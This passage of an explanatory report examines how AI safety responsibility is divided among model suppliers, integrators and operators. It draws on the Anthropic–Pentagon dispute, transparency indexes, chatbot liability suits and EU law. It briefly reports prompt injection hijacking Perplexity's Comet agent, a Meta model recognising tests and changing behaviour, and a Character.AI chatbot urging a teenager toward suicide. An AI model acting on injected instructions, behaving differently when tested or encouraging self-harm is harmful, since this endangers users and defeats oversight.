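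The government argues that the military answers to elected leaders and the law, whereas a software company answers to its owners. Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had other vendors who would never hold "any veto power" over it. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department, said that Anthropic had proposed in December 2025 that officials call the company in real time if they needed an exception to one of its limits. This raised a practical worry, because a commander in the middle of an operation can't sensibly wait for a supplier to respond. Anthropic's lack of access also supports the government's case, because a company that cannot see how the military is using its model is badly placed to judge a particular operation.

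Amodei wrote to Michael that the limits came from Anthropic's understanding of how its models behave and fail. The company did not claim to be judging operations. A supplier has this kind of knowledge about its product and a customer often lacks it, which supports the limit on autonomous weapons fairly well. A manufacturer that says its product isn't reliable enough for a certain job is doing ordinary safety work, and the department could answer such a claim with test results. The limit on surveillance is harder to defend this way because it rests mostly on a view about what the law ought to forbid, and elected officials have a better claim to decide that.

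The department could also have bought from another supplier, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it switch. But switching takes time once a model is part of many systems, and the department allowed 180 days when it decided to remove Claude. A restriction that looks like a normal term of sale at the start can therefore give the supplier leverage later.

### The supply chain designation and two court rulings

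On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the department's terms. He threatened to declare it a supply chain risk or to invoke the Defense Production Act, which he said could compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. He was thus threatening to treat the same company either as a danger to national security or as essential to it. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced the supply chain risk designation and barred military contractors from doing business with the company. Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March. A day later Michael emailed Amodei that he thought they were "very close" on the latest draft contract.

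In his memorandum justifying the designation, Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during combat. To do that, Anthropic would have needed the control a company has over a service it operates, and it did not have that control. The department later backed away from the claim in court and argued instead that Anthropic could secretly build its own moral and policy judgements into a model before delivering it.

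On 27 August 2026 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. It found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism and that Anthropic did not fit the legal definition of a supply chain risk. The court also noted the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, which left the question of whether the department trusted Anthropic.

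A federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, reached the opposite result on 25 September in a case about a parallel designation under another law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Huamani's *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026) reports that the judges split 2–1. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department had reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design to keep it from performing certain national security functions. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the majority found "ample support" for treating Claude's continued use by the department or its contractors as a risk.

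The appeals court did not overturn the California ruling, but the Pentagon may keep removing Claude and barring it from defence work. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case with all its judges. The case was still open in mid-November.

The fear that persuaded the majority is about training, which the supplier does however the AI is sold. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the hearing in May, Katsas worried that the model was unpredictable and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box". The worry is reasonable, because tests before deployment can miss behaviour that appears only in rare conditions. But it applies to any developer's model, including the one the Pentagon turned to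 next.

### OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon

OpenAI announced its own deal with the department within hours of the break with Anthropic. It cited three safeguards: the department would use OpenAI's models only in the cloud, OpenAI would run its own safety systems around them, and OpenAI staff with security clearances would take part.

A model that runs only in the cloud can't operate inside a drone or missile that has to work without a connection, but officers could still use it to choose targets and then pass the list to a weapon. Cloud hosting also doesn't guarantee that the supplier can see how its model is used. That depends on who operates the hosting and who receives the logs. OpenAI's models run in Microsoft's cloud without OpenAI seeing the prompts, and Anthropic couldn't see how the department used Claude either.

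The safety systems are the most valuable part of the offer. If OpenAI can run classifiers that block requests, it can stop plainly forbidden ones, a power Anthropic lacked. But many requests will be ambiguous. An analyst who asks a model to search phone records may be looking for one foreign spy or building profiles of thousands of Americans, and the wording could be identical. Narayanan and Kapoor describe the same difficulty with phishing emails. Telling the two uses apart would mean storing many requests and letting someone with the right clearance examine them. An intelligence agency has even stronger reasons than a bank to refuse a supplier that access.

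Hegseth's order on lawful uses also means that if OpenAI's system blocked something the department considered lawful, the department could make the same complaint against OpenAI that it made against Anthropic. If OpenAI set the system to block only what both sides agreed was illegal, it would help catch individual wrongdoers but would hardly restrain the department itself.

Cleared staff can supply some of the missing context. An engineer can warn a team that is about to rely on the model for a task it does badly, which no classifier would do. But the department decides which projects the engineer works on. An engineer who sees something alarming also needs a right to suspend the service, or at least a manager at OpenAI who is allowed to hear about it, and the contract would have to provide for either.

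Amodei wrote in an internal memo that the "safety layer" OpenAI and the department had reportedly agreed on was "safety theater". He was hardly neutral, since he had just lost the customer to OpenAI, and his company's arrangement had given it less technical control than OpenAI was promising. But he knew from experience how little a supplier may see of a classified system.

At the Pentagon, Anthropic's contract gave more protection than its technology, which gave the company no way to see or stop anything. The department took the two clauses seriously enough to spend months trying to remove them. On the commercial clouds, technical access gives more protection than the contract, because classifiers can refuse a request within seconds and a cloud company can suspend an account. OpenAI says it has both kinds of protection at the Pentagon. But if OpenAI and the department disagreed about a lawful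 use, OpenAI's last resort would be to withhold the service, and the department has already shown that it will replace a supplier over such a disagreement.

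## Thirty AI agents and thirteen model developers: what they disclose about safety

A few well-documented cases cannot show how common a division of safety work is. Two studies cover more companies by recording what each tells the public. One, of 30 AI agents, found that products for businesses had the least public safety information. The other, of 13 model developers, found that companies selling mainly to businesses were the most open. Much of this apparent disagreement arises because the studies counted different things. Neither measured how much safety work a company did.

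### How the AI Agent Index was compiled

An AI agent carries out tasks with many steps, such as ordering groceries or updating customer records, with little human supervision. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), Staufer, Feng and colleagues documented 30 agents as they stood at the end of 2025. They began with 95 candidates and kept prominent, general-purpose products that customers could set up without being software engineers. Seven of the researchers filled in 45 fields for each agent, and a colleague checked every entry. The team used public information and did not test the agents. They gave the companies four weeks to correct mistakes and received substantive comments on only four of the 30 entries.

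Eight of the fields concern safety: guardrails, sandboxing (confining the agent to an isolated environment), the risks assessed, internal safety tests, outside testing, benchmark scores, rewards for reporting bugs, and known incidents. An evaluation of the underlying model alone was not supposed to count, because an agent's behaviour also depends on its tools, memory and permissions.

Staufer and colleagues found no information for 135 of the 240 safety entries. Developers disclosed no internal safety results for 25 agents and no outside testing for 23. Twenty-two of the blanks are in the field for known incidents, and some of those agents may not have had any, so the total of 135 slightly overstates how much developers withheld. Without that field, 113 of 210 entries are blank, which is still more than half.

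### Agents on a company's own model and on someone else's

According to Staufer and colleagues, only Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and the Chinese developers run their own models. On that basis, 15 of the 30 agents in the AI Agent Index run on the developer's own model, and 15 rely mainly on another company's.

The best-documented agents come from model makers. The AI Agent Index's *Further Details* counts 13 agents with the highest levels of autonomy and reports published safety evaluations of the agent itself for four of them: OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. The three agents with documented outside testing, Claude, ChatGPT and Codex, also run on their developers' own models.

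Owning the model made no visible difference among the worst-documented agents. Moonshot AI, which makes its own model, and Manus, which doesn't, tied for last place, each with information in one of eight safety fields. Only one of the five Chinese developers published a safety framework, though all five have their own models. Microsoft was among the four companies with the most thorough safety reporting, although its agent builder is in the group that relies on other companies' models.

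The way the researchers filled in the fields also favored model makers. Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight fields, but four of those entries refer to the Claude Opus 4.5 model's safety report, which has a section on misuse of agents. Anthropic could reuse that work for its own agent, while a company that rents a model would have to run and publish its own tests to fill the same fields.

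| Type of agent | Agents | On the developer's own model | Safety entries left blank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 12 | 10 | 42 of 96 (44%) |
| Browser | 5 | 3 | 24 of 40 (60%) |
| Enterprise | 13 | 2 | 69 of 104 (66%) |

Chat agents, most of which consumers can use directly, have fewer blanks than enterprise agents. But 10 of the 12 chat agents run on their developer's own model, compared with only 2 of the 13 enterprise agents, so the totals cannot separate the effect of customer type from the effect of owning the model.

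OpenAI offers a better comparison, because it made agents of both types. It published a safety report for ChatGPT Agent, which runs in a sandbox and asks the user before completing a purchase. Staufer and colleagues found that AgentKit, OpenAI's tool for companies building their own agents, has optional guardrails, but they found little information about built-in ones. They found the same at Zapier and Salesforce, which sell similar tools. The OpenAI comparison covers only one pair of products, but it is the Index's clearest sign that the form of sale matters. It also fits OpenAI's practice of leaving most product-level precautions to its API customers.

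A company that operates its own agent may still disclose little about safety. Perplexity runs its Comet browser, which acts with as much autonomy as any agent in the Index. Staufer and colleagues found no safety evaluation of Comet, no outside testing and no sandboxing. Perplexity had published research on prompt injection, in which hidden instructions in a web page hijack an agent. In 2025, security researchers found several prompt injection vulnerabilities in Comet.

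### HubSpot's agent builder

HubSpot sells software for managing sales and customer relationships. Its Breeze product lets a business create agents by filling in templates, for example an agent that updates a customer's record whenever an email arrives. Breeze runs only on OpenAI's models and selects the model automatically. At least three companies therefore shape each agent. OpenAI trains the model, HubSpot provides the templates and connections, and the business decides what the agent is for.

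The business also decides how closely to supervise the agent. Breeze requires human approval of actions by default, but the business can change that, and an agent that starts automatically can work in the background without approval. HubSpot limits possible damage by restricting which tools an agent can use and which employees can control it. Most actions stay within the business's own databases, which limits harm to outsiders. Staufer and colleagues found no documented way to stop a running Breeze agent.

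HubSpot publishes safety information, mostly the kind that corporate purchasing departments ask for. It lists security and privacy certifications and names a firm that tried to break into the system, but gives neither the methods nor the results of that test. A customer can infer from a data security certificate that strangers are unlikely to steal its records, but can infer little about whether an agent will email the wrong client or obey a malicious instruction in a message.

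Staufer and colleagues point out that HubSpot cannot foresee every use of Breeze and that its customers cannot inspect the model. Cobbe and colleagues call this kind of limited visibility an "accountability horizon". Testing the finished agent therefore falls largely to the customer. A small sales team can set up Breeze in an afternoon, and some customers may have bought it because they have no AI engineers.

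### How the Foundation Model Transparency Index scored developers

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers of large AI models on 100 indicators, each worth one point. Thirty-four indicators cover how the company built its model, 30 cover the model and its release, and 36 cover what happens afterwards, such as monitoring and usage policies. Seven companies prepared their own reports, and the researchers compiled the other six from public sources. Two researchers scored each indicator independently, and the companies could then dispute the scores or disclose more.

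Wan and colleagues also sorted the companies by business model. Companies with their own API but no consumer app in Google's app store counted as business-to-business, those with an app but no API as consumer companies, and those with both as hybrids. The four business-to-business companies averaged 68 points, the seven hybrids 30 and the two consumer companies 22.5. Stanford CRFM's own summary of the project, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), reports that the business-to-business companies earned about five times as many points as the others for transparency about how they build their models.

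In the table, "data and compute" is the total of the points for where training data came from, what it contained and how much computing the model needed. "Safety" is the total for risks, the model's built-in protections and monitoring after release.

| Developer | Business model | Total (of 100) | Data and compute (of 26) | Safety (of 17) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Business-to-business | 95 | 26 | 16 |
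| Writer | Business-to-business | 72 | 18 | 10 |
| AI21 Labs | Business-to-business | 66 | 13 | 11 |
| Amazon | Business-to-business | 39 | 3 | 9 |
| Anthropic | Hybrid | 46 | 3 | 11 |
| Google | Hybrid | 41 | 5 | 6 |
| OpenAI | Hybrid | 35 | 1 | 12 |
| DeepSeek | Hybrid | 32 | 7 | 2 |
| Alibaba | Hybrid | 26 | 4 | 0 |
| Mistral | Hybrid | 18 | 0 | 4 |
| xAI | Hybrid | 14 | 1 | 0 |
| Meta | Consumer | 31 | 7 | 3 |
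| Midjourney | Consumer | 14 | 0 | 0 |

### Protections in their own products and in customers' products

Three indicators relate directly to how a model is sold. They measure whether a developer discloses protections in its own products, for outside developers and for enterprise customers against attacks such as attempts to trick the model into breaking its rules.

| Developer | Own products | Outside developers | Enterprise customers |
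|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, OpenAI, Writer | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Alibaba, Meta, Mistral | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| DeepSeek | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These three indicators belong to a wider topic scored out of five points. Midjourney and xAI each earned two points on that topic, so each missed at least one of the three indicators.

Alibaba, Meta and Mistral described protections for their customers' products but not for their own. Meta told Wan and colleagues that its assistant, Meta AI, had a billion monthly users, yet it disclosed no protections for that service. It did describe Llama Guard, a free filter that outside developers can add to products built on Meta's models, according to Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report*. Meta probably described the filter because outside developers need published instructions to use it, whereas the team behind Meta AI can read internal documents.

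Suppliers often earn the point for outside developers by offering them a tool. Mistral earned its point partly for a "safe mode", which adds protective instructions to a request only if the customer switches it on.

### Why the two studies seem to disagree

This is partly because Wan and colleagues gave many points for topics that the AI Agent Index barely covers, such as training data sources and the electricity used in training. The business-to-business firms lead by the most on these topics. They also lead on safety, averaging 11.5 points out of 17 against 5 for the hybrids, but mostly because Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI scored so poorly. OpenAI earned more safety points than any business-to-business company except IBM, and Anthropic tied with AI21 Labs.

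A company can be very open about its model and still tell customers little about controlling its product. IBM, which is in both studies, earned the highest score in the Transparency Index's history for its model, Granite. But Staufer and colleagues found no documented way to stop four of the agents they studied, including IBM's agent builder, watsonx Orchestrate.

Even without IBM, the other three business-to-business firms average 59 points, almost twice the hybrids' average. On data and compute, those three average 11 points, against 3 for the hybrids and consumer companies together. But Amazon contributed little to this lead. It scored below Anthropic and Google overall and earned the same 3 points as Anthropic on data and compute, so the lead comes from IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs.

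How the researchers gathered information might also have favoured these firms. All four business-to-business companies wrote their own reports, and company-written reports scored about twice as high as those the researchers compiled. However, Google, Meta and OpenAI also wrote their own, and they averaged 36 points, against 68 for the business-to-business firms. The gap therefore remains among companies that wrote their own reports, though this comparison covers only seven companies.

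Size and public attention explain more than business model does. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety group, scored between 31 and 46 whatever their business model. Wan and colleagues suggest that copyright lawsuits and competition discourage companies from discussing training data and computing. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have safety teams and many outsiders examining their products, and they published agent evaluations, which the smaller companies in the AI Agent Index lacked. The same firms can therefore look open in one study and secretive in the other.

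Legal duties are adding to this difference. xAI (2025) states that its safety framework complies with California's frontier AI transparency law. That law covers companies that train the most powerful models, so it does not require a business that only builds agents on someone else's model to publish such a framework.

Business customers may ask model developers and agent vendors for different assurances. Wan and colleagues argue that a company building on a model takes on some of the model's risks and so asks about its data and testing. IBM's advertising for Granite partly addresses these concerns. Buyers of ready-made agent builders seem to ask for security certificates instead. Vendors may also show them test results under a confidentiality agreement, and those results would not appear in either study.

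The samples are too small to settle any of this. Wan and colleagues contacted 23 developers, and one that declined to take part argued that such transparency was not appropriate for enterprise-focused companies. Cohere, which sells mainly to businesses, also declined. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) separately graded companies' safety plans and ranked Cohere last, with 8%. If two or three reluctant business-to-business firms had taken part, they could have greatly reduced that group's lead. The categories are also debatable. Meta counts as a consumer company, yet it published the weights of its flagship model for others to build on, which is the most hands-off way to supply a component.

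### Disclosed work and performed work

These studies measure disclosure, one of the seven safety tasks. A blank entry in the AI Agent Index can mean that a company did no testing or that it tested thoroughly and published nothing. Staufer and colleagues therefore distinguish "none found" from "none", which they use only when a company has confirmed that it doesn't do something. They acknowledge that they may miss internal evaluations because they rely on public information.

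A company can also get a full score for work it does not do. Wan and colleagues award several points for a clear statement that a company does *not* do something, which makes sense in a study of transparency. In Stanford CRFM's *Mistral Transparency Report*, Mistral earned three points for its policies on bug bounties, reporting flaws and legal protection for good-faith researchers, although it has none of these policies. Its terms of service forbid outsiders to test for vulnerabilities, and the researchers accepted the ban as a clear disclosure that the policies do not exist. Those were all the points Mistral received for monitoring after release, and three of its four safety points in the table above.

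The point Mistral scored for enterprise protections has a similar problem. Mistral earned it for measures such as privacy compliance and the option to run its models on a customer's own hardware, where Mistral is less able to notice misuse.

Published safety plans are also weak evidence that companies do safety work. The highest grade in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* was 34%, for Anthropic, and the median was 18%. Many commitments were so vague that outsiders could not determine whether a company had kept them. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) judged that companies' safety practices fell short of emerging standards despite their public commitments.

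Test results are better evidence, but they are harder to rely on when a model behaves differently under test. In 2025 Meta did not name any outside evaluators to Wan and colleagues. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report*, on a later model, includes outside testing by Apollo Research, which found that the model recognised tests more often than any other model Apollo had examined. Meta followed this up and reported signs that it affected the model's behaviour in three of 20 evaluations. None of the three concerned dangerous capabilities or the decision to release the model.

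Enforcement statistics come closest to a record of work done, because a company has to find and act against rule-breakers before it can count them. One of the 100 indicators covers these statistics. Anthropic was the only developer to earn every point on usage policies, including the one for enforcement statistics.

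## Google and Character.AI: when a model supplier can be sued

In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, who had spent months talking to chatbots on an app called Character.AI. The defendants included Character Technologies, which ran the app, and Google, which Garcia said had supplied the underlying technology. The parties settled before trial, so no court decided who was at fault, but the case produced a ruling on when a company that supplies AI technology can be sued over another company's product.

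### Garcia's account

In May 2025, the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida issued the ruling in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. The defendants had asked the court to dismiss the case. A judge considering such a request assumes that the plaintiff's factual claims are true and asks whether they would justify a lawsuit, so the account below is Garcia's.

Character.AI offers chatbots that play fictional people, celebrities and professionals. The chatbots stutter, appear to type and often insist that they are real. Sewell began using the app in April 2023 and grew attached to characters from *Game of Thrones*. Some conversations became sexual. He withdrew from his family and quit his basketball team. His therapist, who did not know about the app, blamed social media. In February 2024 his parents took away his phone. He found it five days later and told one of the characters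 that he could "come home" to it right then. The chatbot replied by urging him to, and he died by suicide shortly afterwards.

Before founding Character Technologies, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas worked at Google on LaMDA, a language model for open-ended conversation. In 2021 they wanted to release it to the public. Google refused, citing its safety and fairness policies, and some of its employees warned that people might read too much meaning into a model's words. Shazeer and De Freitas left that November and launched Character.AI about a year later. In May 2023 Google began supplying the startup with specialised computing through its cloud business.

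In August 2024 Google licensed Character Technologies' model in a $2.7 billion deal and rehired both founders. Garcia alleged that the founders had set up the startup to get around Google's safety rules, and that the deal left only a shell behind. If the company was a shell, she might not have recovered much by suing it alone. But Sewell had died five months before the deal, so the claim that Google was a supplier to the app he used had to rest on Google's earlier contributions.

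### When the maker of a part is liable

Under the component-parts doctrine in American law, as the Florida court applied it, the supplier of a component can be liable for harm caused by the finished product in only two cases. The first is when the component itself is defective and causes the harm. The second is when the supplier substantially participates in integrating the component into the product's design. In that case, the plaintiff must also show that the integration made the product defective and that this defect caused the harm.

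If brakes crack, their maker is liable because the brakes themselves are defective. If the brakes are sound but too weak for a heavy truck, their maker is liable only if it played a substantial role in designing them into the truck. Similarly, a language model that encourages self-harm in any app might count as a defective component. A model that suits adult novelists might not, but its supplier could still be liable if its engineers helped turn it into a homework tutor for twelve-year-olds.

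Two older cases the court discussed limit the doctrine. In one, a plaintiff had taken a generic drug whose maker had copied a brand-name company's label, and the judge ruled that this did not make the brand-name company a component supplier. In the other, a company had worked with the carmaker Saturn on the design of its seats, and the judge held that this collaboration alone was not substantial participation in integrating them. The judge observed that most parts have to fit the product they go into.

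### How the ruling treated Google

Judge Anne Conway followed the drug-label case on one point. Google would not have supplied a component if Character Technologies had merely used technology similar to LaMDA that Google had made public, because publishing research does not make a company the supplier of what others build with it.

But Garcia also alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to Character.AI's development, and that the startup could not have built or maintained the app without Google's computing resources. Conway held that these allegations, if true, supported the claim that Google substantially participated in integrating its models into the app. The alleged defect was the model's human-like manner, which led Sewell to read too much meaning into its output.

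The reasoning about computing is the weakest part of the ruling. Specialised chips make a chatbot possible, but a cloud company that rents them out does not necessarily influence how its customer designs the chatbot or whether it flirts with a child. If the case had continued, Garcia would probably have needed evidence that Google's own model, or its engineers' work, shaped how the characters talked. Google denied any such role, saying it "did not create, design, or manage" the app "or any component part of it" (Claims Journal, *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother's Lawsuit*, 2025).

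Conway also let Garcia argue that Google had aided and abetted Character Technologies. That claim requires substantial help and actual knowledge of the wrongdoing, and routine business services do not count as substantial help. Conway distinguished Google's cloud services, which allegedly catered to the startup's specific needs, from a social network that anybody can join. On knowledge, she relied on allegations that Google had learned of LaMDA's dangers from internal reports. A supplier's safety research can therefore become evidence against it, which gives companies a reason to investigate less. The component-parts claim doesn't create the same incentive, because strict product liability does not depend on what the supplier knew.

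On negligence, Conway wrote that the defendants had released the app and were in a position to control the risk, but did not separately discuss what Google could have done to protect Sewell. Several of the design faults Garcia listed were in the app, which did not confirm users' ages, gave them no way to report problems and did not let them exclude indecent content. Character Technologies could have changed all of these, but Google's power to do so would have depended on its contracts and on how closely the companies worked together in practice.

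Conway held that the operator's app, Character.AI, counted as a product where Garcia's claims concerned its design rather than the ideas expressed in it. She also declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's words as speech protected by the First Amendment. According to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*, only the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress failed.

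In January 2026 Garcia agreed to settle with Character Technologies, its founders and Google, before the court had decided whether either company was liable. ABC 17 News reports that the defendants also settled four other cases, in New York, Colorado and Texas, and that the terms were not immediately available. The court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the suit, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). Other plaintiffs can therefore use the ruling on Google as a guide to framing a claim against a supplier, but it doesn't show whether they could prove one.

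### Suits against OpenAI over ChatGPT

Plaintiffs who sue over ChatGPT do not need the component-parts doctrine to reach OpenAI, because it both trains the model and runs the service. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI for wrongful death, product liability and negligence. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports their claim that OpenAI could block conversations, and did so when users sought copyrighted material, but chose not to when users talked about self-harm. Such a claim can be made only against a company that is able to intervene in conversations.

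OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Raine's death. It says that ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had told the chatbot he'd had suicidal thoughts for years before using it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). In a separate suit over a shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Because OpenAI runs ChatGPT itself, plaintiffs know which company to sue, but OpenAI can still dispute whether it did anything wrong.

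These cases have moved slowly. In February 2026 a judge grouped Raine's suit with 11 others, over the family's objection, and paused them until a coordinating judge took over (Superior Court of California, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). In August that judge was still approving the plaintiffs' lead lawyers (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026). The litigation also names Microsoft, so it may again raise the question of how far liability reaches beyond the operator. A federal judge has separately refused to dismiss or pause a suit over a man who killed his mother and himself (Daily Journal, *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026).

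State governments have also sued OpenAI. Florida filed suit in June 2026, and eight more states did so on 14 October (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). The eight mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded safety claims about ChatGPT, particularly to parents, and also of collecting children's data without proper consent. Oregon filed a $2 billion suit in November over age checks and parental controls (EconoTimes, *Oregon Attorney General Files $2 Billion ChatGPT Safety Lawsuit*, 2026).

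California filed its own suit, on different grounds, against the OpenAI Foundation on 16 November. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026), the state accuses OpenAI of developing and testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards, and of misleading the public about safety. OpenAI would have to answer most of these accusations even if it sold its models only through an API, because it would still have to train and test them.

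The coordinated ChatGPT cases concern GPT-4o, according to Tech Justice Law's *Case Update*. FoloToy's talking bear used the same model by default. A family harmed by the bear would have had to sue a toymaker in Singapore, or show that OpenAI had supplied a defective component or substantially participated in building the toy. OpenAI's general advice to API customers probably would not count as substantial participation. The family would have had a better argument that the model was defective, since OpenAI had already acknowledged that its safeguards were less reliable in long conversations.

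### The airline's chatbot and the hiring software

A business that deploys a chatbot can be responsible for its answers even if the business did not build or modify the model. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot told a grieving passenger, Jake Moffatt, that passengers could claim a bereavement discount after booking. The airline's policy did not allow this. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The British Columbia tribunal rejected that argument, as Blycha and colleagues note, and awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages. Moffatt did not have to find out who had built the chatbot or which company had made the mistake. The decision, on a small claim before a Canadian tribunal, does not bind courts elsewhere, but it follows an ordinary rule that a company is responsible for what it tells customers on its website.

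A vendor that does part of its customer's job may also be responsible for the results. In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), a federal judge in California considered a claim that Workday, which sells AI software for screening job applicants, had acted as the employers' agent. Like Conway's ruling, the decision let the claim proceed without settling it. The same reasoning could extend to managed integration when the system makes decisions for the customer.

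### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

People in the European Union will soon be able to sue the supplier more easily. The revised Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, so courts have yet to interpret it. It treats software as a product whether customers install it, use it through the cloud or subscribe to it as a service. The Directive largely rules out the argument Character Technologies made in Florida, that its app was a service and therefore outside product liability.

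A claimant has to prove harm, a defect and a causal link between them, but does not have to prove carelessness. Harm includes medically recognised damage to psychological health. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect. Courts deciding this consider reasonably foreseeable use and the product's ability to keep learning after it goes on sale, as Blycha and colleagues note.

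The manufacturer of the finished product is liable. The maker of a defective component that made the product defective is also liable, provided that the manufacturer integrated the component or agreed to its integration. Unlike under the second American route, the claimant does not have to show that the supplier helped. The supplier is not liable if the defect comes from the design of the finished product or from the manufacturer's instructions. If both are liable, the claimant can recover the full amount from either.

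With the homework tutor, the developer and the education company would probably argue about which of them caused the defect. If the model gave dangerous advice to a child who had clearly stated her age, her parents could claim that the model was defective. The developer could reply that the defect was in the tutor's design, because the education company had written poor instructions or switched off a filter.

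The Directive also changes how the law treats updates. Under the previous rules, a manufacturer could avoid liability by showing that a defect probably didn't exist when it put the product on the market. That defence no longer works if the defect results from software, an update or the lack of a necessary safety update, as long as the cause was within the manufacturer's control, which includes being able to supply updates. A company can therefore have to pay for harm that an update would have prevented, even though the Directive doesn't require it to issue updates.

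The form of sale may therefore matter a lot for updates. A developer that hosts its model can change it for every customer at once, so it will find it hard to deny having control. One that has published the model's weights can release a safer version but cannot replace the copies customers already run, and courts will have to decide how much control that leaves. The Directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into a product for sale can still be liable for that product.

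### What companies changed after being sued

After the ruling, Character Technologies pointed to safety updates it had made since news of Garcia's lawsuit, Futurism reports. In November 2025 it went much further and stopped letting users under 18 have open-ended conversations with its characters. OpenAI published a list of safeguards it hoped to improve on the day the Raines sued, and it added parental controls to ChatGPT the following month. These were changes to the products, not just payments, though the lawsuits may not have been the only reason for them, since legislators and regulators were also pressing both companies at the time.

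There is less sign of change at the supplier. When PIRG tested sign-up forms in March 2026, two months after Google settled, Google did not ask whether the testers were building a product for minors. One settlement on undisclosed terms may not have been enough to make Google investigate its customers, especially since it could regard its close ties to Character Technologies as unusual.

California's SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, makes some of this work a legal duty for operators of companion chatbots, meaning those that can meet users' social needs and sustain a relationship. As passed, it requires operators to tell users that they are talking to an AI if they might think otherwise, and to have a published procedure for dealing with suicidal thoughts, including referrals to crisis services. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must remind the user to take a break at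 least every three hours and take reasonable measures to prevent the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or encouraging sexual conduct. People harmed by a violation can sue.

SB 243 defines an operator as whoever makes the chatbot platform available to users in California. Character Technologies clearly qualifies. A supplier that only licenses a model to such a company apparently does not, though it would be the operator of any companion chatbot it ran itself. The law therefore assigns the safety work to the company that can see the conversation, and does not require the supplier to check whether that company does the work.

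### Who pays in the end

When several companies contribute to a harm, a court may have to divide the cost among them. In *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, Hilbert (2026) proposes dividing it according to how specifically each company's decisions shaped the harmful output and how foreseeable the harm was. For example, if an integrator removes the safety measures from a model it uses through an API, it should bear more of the cost and the developer less. Hilbert admits that each share is difficult to prove. He suggests borrowing a rule from American law on toxic waste cleanup, which requires each contributor to prove that its share should be smaller. Such a rule would encourage suppliers and integrators to keep records of what they tested and what they told each other.

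Companies can also divide the cost in advance by contract. An indemnity is a promise to cover another company's losses. If the education company indemnifies the developer, a family may win money from the developer, which can then recover it from the education company. The new EU Directive forbids contracts that limit what an injured person can claim, but it lets companies recover money from each other. In some cases, the manufacturer of a product can also agree not to seek repayment from a small software maker.

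An indemnity can therefore remove much of the incentive to prevent harm that liability gives a supplier. This matters little if the company best able to prevent the harm still pays for it. An education company that knows it will pay for poor age settings has a good reason to fix them. But it has no way to fix defects in the model, because it cannot retrain it, so making it pay for those defects does little to prevent them. Suppliers with many customers to choose from are still in a good position to demand such terms. The terms of Garcia's settlement are undisclosed, so outsiders cannot tell how Google and Character Technologies split the cost.

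An indemnity also protects a supplier only if the company that gave it can pay. If a small toymaker goes bankrupt after a child dies, a supplier that is liable may have to pay the family and never get the money back. A supplier that takes this risk seriously would want to know what the toymaker is building, how it tested the toy and whether it has insurance.

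## Waymo, Cruise and Tesla: developers that run their own robotaxis

A robotaxi company that writes its own driving software has no integrator to blame when a car harms someone, whereas the maker of a chatbot's underlying model often does. Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company, Alphabet, develops the software, owns the cars and carries passengers in them. Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), worked the same way until GM gave up on robotaxis in December 2024. Tesla runs a taxi service and also sells car owners driver-assistance software related to the software in its taxis. This makes it the industry's closest match to OpenAI, which sells access to its models through an API and also runs ChatGPT.

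### How Waymo looks after its fleet

Waymo's robotaxis have no driver on board, so remote assistants respond to queries from the software when it cannot interpret a scene, while the software continues to do the driving.

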